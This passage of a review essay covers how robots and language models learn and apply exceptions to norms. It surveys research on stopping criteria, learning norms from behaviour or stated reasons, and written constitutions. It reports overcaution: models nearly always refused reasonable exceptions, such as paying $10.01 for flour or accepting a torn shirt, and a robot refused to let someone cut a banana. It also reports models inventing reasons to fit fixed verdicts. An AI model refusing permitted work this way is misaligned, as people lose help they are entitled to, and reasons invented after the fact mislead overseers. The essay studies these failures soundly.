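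The experts disagreed about the value behind one exception. If someone asks for a patient's medical data, the robot shares it unless the patient has not consented or the person asking has no authority to see it. Two experts thought the consent condition protected the patient's autonomy. Another thought it simply reflected a legal requirement, and De Sanctis and colleagues accepted that view. The robot behaves the same way on either view, just as people can use one of Väyrynen's hedged principles without agreeing on its basis. The difference would matter if the designers had to extend the rule to an unconscious patient who had never been asked. They should consider what the patient would have wanted if the exception protects autonomy, but find out who the law allows to decide for the patient if it reflects a legal requirement.

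### When to stop adding exceptions

Townsend and colleagues say that even with their process, designers "cannot be sure" of having identified every defeater, and they share Horty's doubts about fully qualified rules. Like Calinescu and colleagues, they quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody can produce rules for what a person should do in every conceivable set of circumstances. Arnold and Scheutz have the same worry about riders, but a robot's designers must at some point decide that its rules are good enough to use.

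Townsend and colleagues suggest stopping when it is reasonably obvious that a rule needs no further refinement, or when more work would not increase anyone's confidence in it. They compare this to Holton's "that's it". But people also stop gaining confidence when they run out of ideas. A group that had never thought about unconscious users could have felt quite sure of the original fall rule. De Sanctis and colleagues' last expert suggested only minor changes, which is encouraging, but people with similar training are likely to overlook similar things.

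Calinescu and colleagues list the lack of formal stopping criteria among the field's open problems. They would cancel a robot if its designers couldn't agree on a stable set of rules, and would count the cancellation as a success. Canceling it protects people from rules the designers know are inadequate, but not from a rule like the first fall alarm, which might have seemed stable.

A rough estimate of how many exceptions are missing might help the designers. Suppose some nurses and some engineers look for exceptions to the same rule without talking to each other. The nurses find ten and the engineers find eight, with four on both lists. The engineers found 40% of the nurses' exceptions. If they also found about 40% of all the exceptions, the total is about 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20. The two lists contain 14 between them, so about six are still missing. (Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake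 in much the same way.) The true number missing is probably higher, because both groups would tend to miss the exceptions that are harder to think of. Even an estimate of six would give the designers a reason to keep looking.

The designers could also let the robot ask someone when it meets a case that its rules don't cover. The dressing robot can already contact a support team, and a person who answered the call would know what to do about a grieving woman at a window. But the robot would first have to recognise that the case was unusual. Under the original fall rule, it would have had no reason to ask anyone about the unconscious man, because the rule already prohibited a call.

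## Can a machine learn a norm's purpose from examples or from stated reasons?

Designers could let a robot learn the exceptions to its rules, as people do, instead of writing in every one. Alan Turing allowed for this possibility in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He was answering the argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. He agreed that no set of rules does. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty light could show both at once. She might decide that stopping is safest, but that decision could cause another difficulty later.

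Turing replied that the argument depends on confusing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is an instruction a person can be aware of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature that applies to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People could obey laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct. Similarly, a computer in a pharmacy could follow its program exactly and serve people in the right order, even if no line in it mentions queues.

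Alan Turing thought it could be very hard to work out the laws of someone's behaviour by watching them. He had written a short program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they hadn't tried. People are presumably more regular than that program, but a machine that learns norms by watching people also has to predict cases it hasn't seen.

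### Things that people never do

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches people and looks for a reward function, a way of scoring situations or actions that would make sense of what they do. It then acts to score highly itself. Arnold and Scheutz object that people may never do something because it is forbidden or just because it isn't worth doing. Suppose a robot watches a pharmacy for a month and never sees a customer walk behind the counter and take tablets, or hop to the till on one leg. Only the first is forbidden, but the robot can't learn this from the customers' behaviour alone. If it does see someone behind the counter, she may be breaking a norm without anyone noticing.

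Arnold and Scheutz argue that even a robot that has learned to behave as people do will need to know why they behave that way when it faces new situations. People hardly ever push each other, but someone should push a distracted pedestrian out of the path of a truck. A robot would have no incentive to do this unless its reward function also gave weight to the pedestrian's safety, and Arnold and Scheutz doubt that it typically would.

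Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the method on a simulated care robot. A patient occasionally signals that he wants care, or that he no longer wants it, and the robot should follow his latest signal. The program learned from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. In each of 500 trials, it then did the wrong thing at 30% to 70% of steps. Kasenberg and colleagues explain that it failed because its rewards depended only on the present situation, which didn't include the patient's last signal.

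But the situation did include whether the robot had given care a moment ago. The robot could have obeyed the norm through a simple habit of following any signal it received and otherwise repeating its last choice. The program apparently couldn't learn this habit because it scored situations rather than the choices made in them. The experiment therefore shows less about learning from behaviour than about one scoring method. Kasenberg and colleagues' broader worry still applies, because designers who must tell a program which past events matter already need to know much of the norm.

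Praise and blame give a learner more information. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could learn from them. The model enters a simulated place as a newcomer, such as a café where it has to order at the counter and then leave. Everyone there follows a hidden norm, such as queuing in a zigzag or using only certain doors, and a red X appears on anyone who breaks it. The model has 200 steps to work out the norm and must then follow it in new situations, some in a different building.

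The models tested included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best one finished its task without breaking the norm in 55.3% of the tests. The models sometimes changed their behaviour after receiving a red X themselves, but they learned little from what the others did or from the marks the others received. Further training barely improved this. Fifty people also took part, but Li and colleagues report only the best human result for each norm, so the results show that people can do the tasks but not how well a typical person does them.

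All 50 norms in the test are arbitrary, like those in *Reading the Room*, so they have no purpose to learn. A newcomer to a real café could guess that people leave the door clear so that others can get in, but there is no such reason for a zigzag.

### Putting a learned norm into words

Arnold and Scheutz would combine learning from data with reasoning about explicit norms. They divide the task into four parts, which a machine might learn together:

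1. Which situations belong to the same kind of context.
2. Which norms apply in that context, in a form that the machine can state.
3. Which of those norms to follow when it can't follow them all.
4. How best to achieve its goals within the norms it has chosen.

Their example is a stranger asking for directions. This can happen in a hotel lobby, in a car park or over the phone, so the surroundings don't define the context. It requires only one person who wants directions and another who might know the way. The norm is roughly that you should tell someone the way if they ask and you know it. But you needn't tell a stranger the way to your partner's workplace, speak aloud in a theatre or help a robber find his way out of a shopping centre. To cover such cases, Arnold and Scheutz suggest adding the condition that the context is "normal".

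The machine would then have to learn what "normal" means, and it can't just mean "usual". A deaf person asking for directions may be unusual, but she should still get directions, in writing. Her case changes how to help but, unlike the robber's, doesn't remove the duty to help. Arnold and Scheutz say that researchers know how to do the fourth part of the task but that the first three remain open problems.

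*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, by Scheutz and Little, describes a program that learns norms from shoppers who follow them in a simulated supermarket. If the shoppers take only one action in a given position, the program treats that action as obligatory. If they take several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats any other action in that position as forbidden. It then uses trial and error only to choose among the permitted actions.

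The program could find the shopping baskets almost every time from the start, while an ordinary learner needed more than 1,000 attempts to become reliable. The program also broke no norms, while an ordinary learner practising the full shopping trip could break more than 50 in one early attempt.

But many of the "obligations" the program learned are probably just efficient routes. It found an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 positions it might have to walk through. It learned from another program that lost a point for every step, so it classed turning left as obligatory wherever turning left was quickest. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an unobserved action may be merely inefficient. To avoid breaking norms, their program treats such an action as forbidden anyway, so if it had never seen a shopper step aside for a paramedic, it would not step aside either.

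The program can also find more general norms by comparing two shopping trips. It inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. Shoppers do have a duty to pay, but someone buying one lettuce doesn't need a basket. The two trips don't show which steps are duties and which are conveniences, or whether a shopper paid to respect the shop's property or to avoid arrest.

People can state a prohibition that nobody would demonstrate, such as "don't go behind the counter". Olson's doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), develops a way for machines to learn norms from what people say. His system works out which norms a speaker believes in, even when her statements conflict, and combines many speakers' statements to estimate what a population believes. Because people can state bad norms as well as good ones, it also applies moral principles before adopting a norm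 as its own. Olson complains that his phone's assistant doesn't know "that, or why," it shouldn't tell him the weather while he is asleep. Telling it to be quiet at night would teach it that it shouldn't. But he might want it to wake him for a flood warning, and it could work that out only if it knew why he wanted quiet.

### Language models and the one-cent exception

Before large language models became widespread, researchers tried to give machines social knowledge by collecting it. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gathered 155,000 norms by asking paid workers when a given behaviour would be expected, acceptable or unexpected. For example, a waiter may usually drink soda, and people may usually drink soda while they work, but a waiter shouldn't drink it while working. Each entry records the circumstances and a judgement, but not the reason for it. Ziems and colleagues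 thought listing every relevant circumstance would be intractable, so they trained models to extend the collection. Other people judged only about half of the workers' entries fully correct, partly because they knew different customs from the workers.

Language models learn from text in which people also complain, apologise and explain themselves, which weakens the objection about things that people never do. The sentence "you can't go back there, those drugs could kill someone", for example, gives a model both a prohibition and its purpose. Arnold and Scheutz considered training language models on human preferences, but expected only incremental improvements. They asked whether teaching "wait for your turn" would take 100 comparisons, 1,000 or more, and pointed out that the people making the comparisons might disagree.

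Some later evidence suggests that language models do respond to purposes. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that when models judged whether someone had broken a rule, both the rule's text and its purpose affected their answers, as they affect people's. This held when the researchers changed the models' instructions and the rating scale. On one set of stories, the models gave the text more weight than the researchers expected.

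Models that judge a rule well may still apply it badly. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 13 models and 303 Americans ten scenarios, each with six versions that broke a policy by different amounts. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake but not to pay more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. About 92% of people would buy it. In another, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. About 73% would accept the return. The models nearly always refused such exceptions.

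People also considered how far each case departed from the policy. About 60% would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside a restaurant's delivery area, but only 9% would approve one 15 miles outside. The models' answers mostly didn't vary this way. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 versions, and Google's models, the most flexible, did so in 48. The models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and their developers have since released newer ones.

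The people may not have been right every time. A shopping assistant that spends someone else's money has a reason to be strict, since the friend gave it a limit and not permission to use its judgment. The scenarios also required a yes or no answer, so nobody could check with the friend. But it is hard to defend refusing to replace a torn shirt because it isn't in its original condition, when that requirement presumably exists to stop customers from returning clothes they have damaged.

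### Training on answers and on explanations

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then trained two models on people's responses. Some versions learned only from yes-or-no answers, while others also learned from people's explanations, for example that a customer shouldn't pay for damage that wasn't her fault. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's refusal rate and people's.

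| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations helped GPT-4o much more than bare answers did, even though it received explanations from only 50 people and answers from all 303. The two figures cover slightly different scenarios. Gemini did somewhat better with bare answers than with explanations. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can help a model, but it doesn't show that they are necessary.

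The last row is the most relevant to purposes, because a model that has learned why people make exceptions should be able to make them in new scenarios. Both models improved on scenarios they hadn't trained on. But Gemini matched people better on those scenarios than on the ones it had trained on, which is odd if it was learning the reasons for particular exceptions. It might have become more lenient in general, though DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues concluded from a further analysis that this didn't explain their results. They also say that Gemini improved on new scenarios after training on answers alone, so the explanations may not have caused its improvement.

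*ContextAdapt* (2026) can detect a model that is merely lenient because it counts two kinds of mistake separately: keeping to the usual rule when an exception applies, and claiming an exception when its conditions aren't met. A model that granted exceptions more often would make fewer of the first mistake but more of the second. The paper also compares cases that differ only in how much is at stake and should therefore get the same answer. However, three other language models grade the responses, so a mistake all three share would go unnoticed.

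### Constitutions for robots and chatbots

A developer can also give a model written principles, often called a constitution. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models write constitutions for robots. One model suggested a dangerous change to a photograph of an ordinary home or office, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and another edited the photograph to show it. The first model then wrote instructions a robot might receive there, and rules to prevent harm, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

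To improve a rule, a model generated a case in which the rule went wrong, amended the rule to cover it, and repeated the process. For example, Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which might stop the robot from performing life-saving surgery. An amendment allows the robot to minimise harm instead. After about ten rounds, the rules tended to be long and quite general.

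Sermanet and colleagues measured how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people about whether an instruction was undesirable. They also ran a reversed test, telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution strictly.

| Constitution | Length (characters) | Agreement, ordinary test | Agreement, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
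| Three Laws, ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same rules, five rounds | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| "Good Person", one round | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Amendment improved the 32 generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse. Sermanet and colleagues tried 339 constitutions, so the best scores are probably partly due to luck. They work at Google DeepMind and used Google's model for this comparison, whereas DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues are academics.

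The "Good Person" constitution has two lines and relies on the model's understanding of what is good. In the ordinary test, it did slightly better than a constitution about 300 times as long. In the reversed test, it did much worse because the model no longer had that understanding. A short statement of purpose can therefore work as well as many rules, but only if the reader already knows roughly what that purpose requires.

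The model also had to understand the purpose of the rules in the long constitutions. In a live demonstration, it refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Anyone who knew why people protect fragile things would have allowed it. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect and that a model has to interpret its rules with common sense.

Companies that make chatbots use both fixed rules and explained purposes. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does include. The constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic thinks firm rules make most sense where mistakes would be severe, where the model's judgment may be unreliable, or where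 flexibility would encourage people to manipulate it.

Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a rule that doesn't serve its purpose. Suppose it trains a model to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their feelings, even if that wouldn't help them. The model might learn that it should protect itself rather than look after people, and apply that lesson elsewhere.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, relies more on ranking instructions by authority. Businesses that use a model and their customers can change many of its defaults, but they can't override the highest rules. Within that ranking, the model should consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, so they aren't evidence of what the models have learned.

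### Where a correct verdict comes from

A model's own account of its reasons is weak evidence of what produced its verdict. When DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider only consequences, it refused to buy the flour because the friend might be upset. When they told it to consider virtues, it refused because honesty and respect required it to keep to her limit. Different moral theories can support the same verdict, but here the reasons changed with the request while the verdict stayed the same. It seems more likely that the model produced reasons to fit its decision than that it used them to reach it. People do this too, including those who kept condemning the man who ate his dog after their reasons had failed.

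*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when the rules it states agree with what it does. Training on 756 examples in eight categories also improved the match in two categories that the researchers had held back. A closer match would make a model's stated rules more useful for predicting its behaviour. But a model can achieve a match by changing its explanation to suit its behaviour, and a bad rule can match bad behaviour perfectly. The method also favours precise rules over vague ones such as "be respectful", because people or models judging the match are more likely to agree about a precise rule. A purpose such as dignity may be hard to state precisely.

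Changing one thing and seeing whether the verdict changes gives better evidence. The reversed test does this by disrupting the model's sense of what is good. Agreement fell by 50 percentage points with no constitution and by about seven with the longest constitution in the table. This suggests that the model's own understanding produced most of the correct verdicts when it had no constitution, and that the written rules could support many of them when it had the longest one. A high score in the ordinary test therefore doesn't show that a model got its answers from its constitution.

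The experiments on rule-breaking test purposes more directly, because they vary a rule's purpose separately from its text. If a model's verdict changes when only the purpose changes, the purpose must have affected the verdict. The model could still be relying on similar stories in its training text, especially for well-known examples such as vehicles in a park.

Experimenters could do the same with the flour. Suppose the friend sets her $10 limit because she doesn't want the shop to overcharge her, so paying one more cent would be fine. Now suppose she is entering a baking contest that disqualifies any cake with an ingredient costing more than $10. The instruction and price are the same, but a model that had learned only that people don't care about a cent would get her disqualified.
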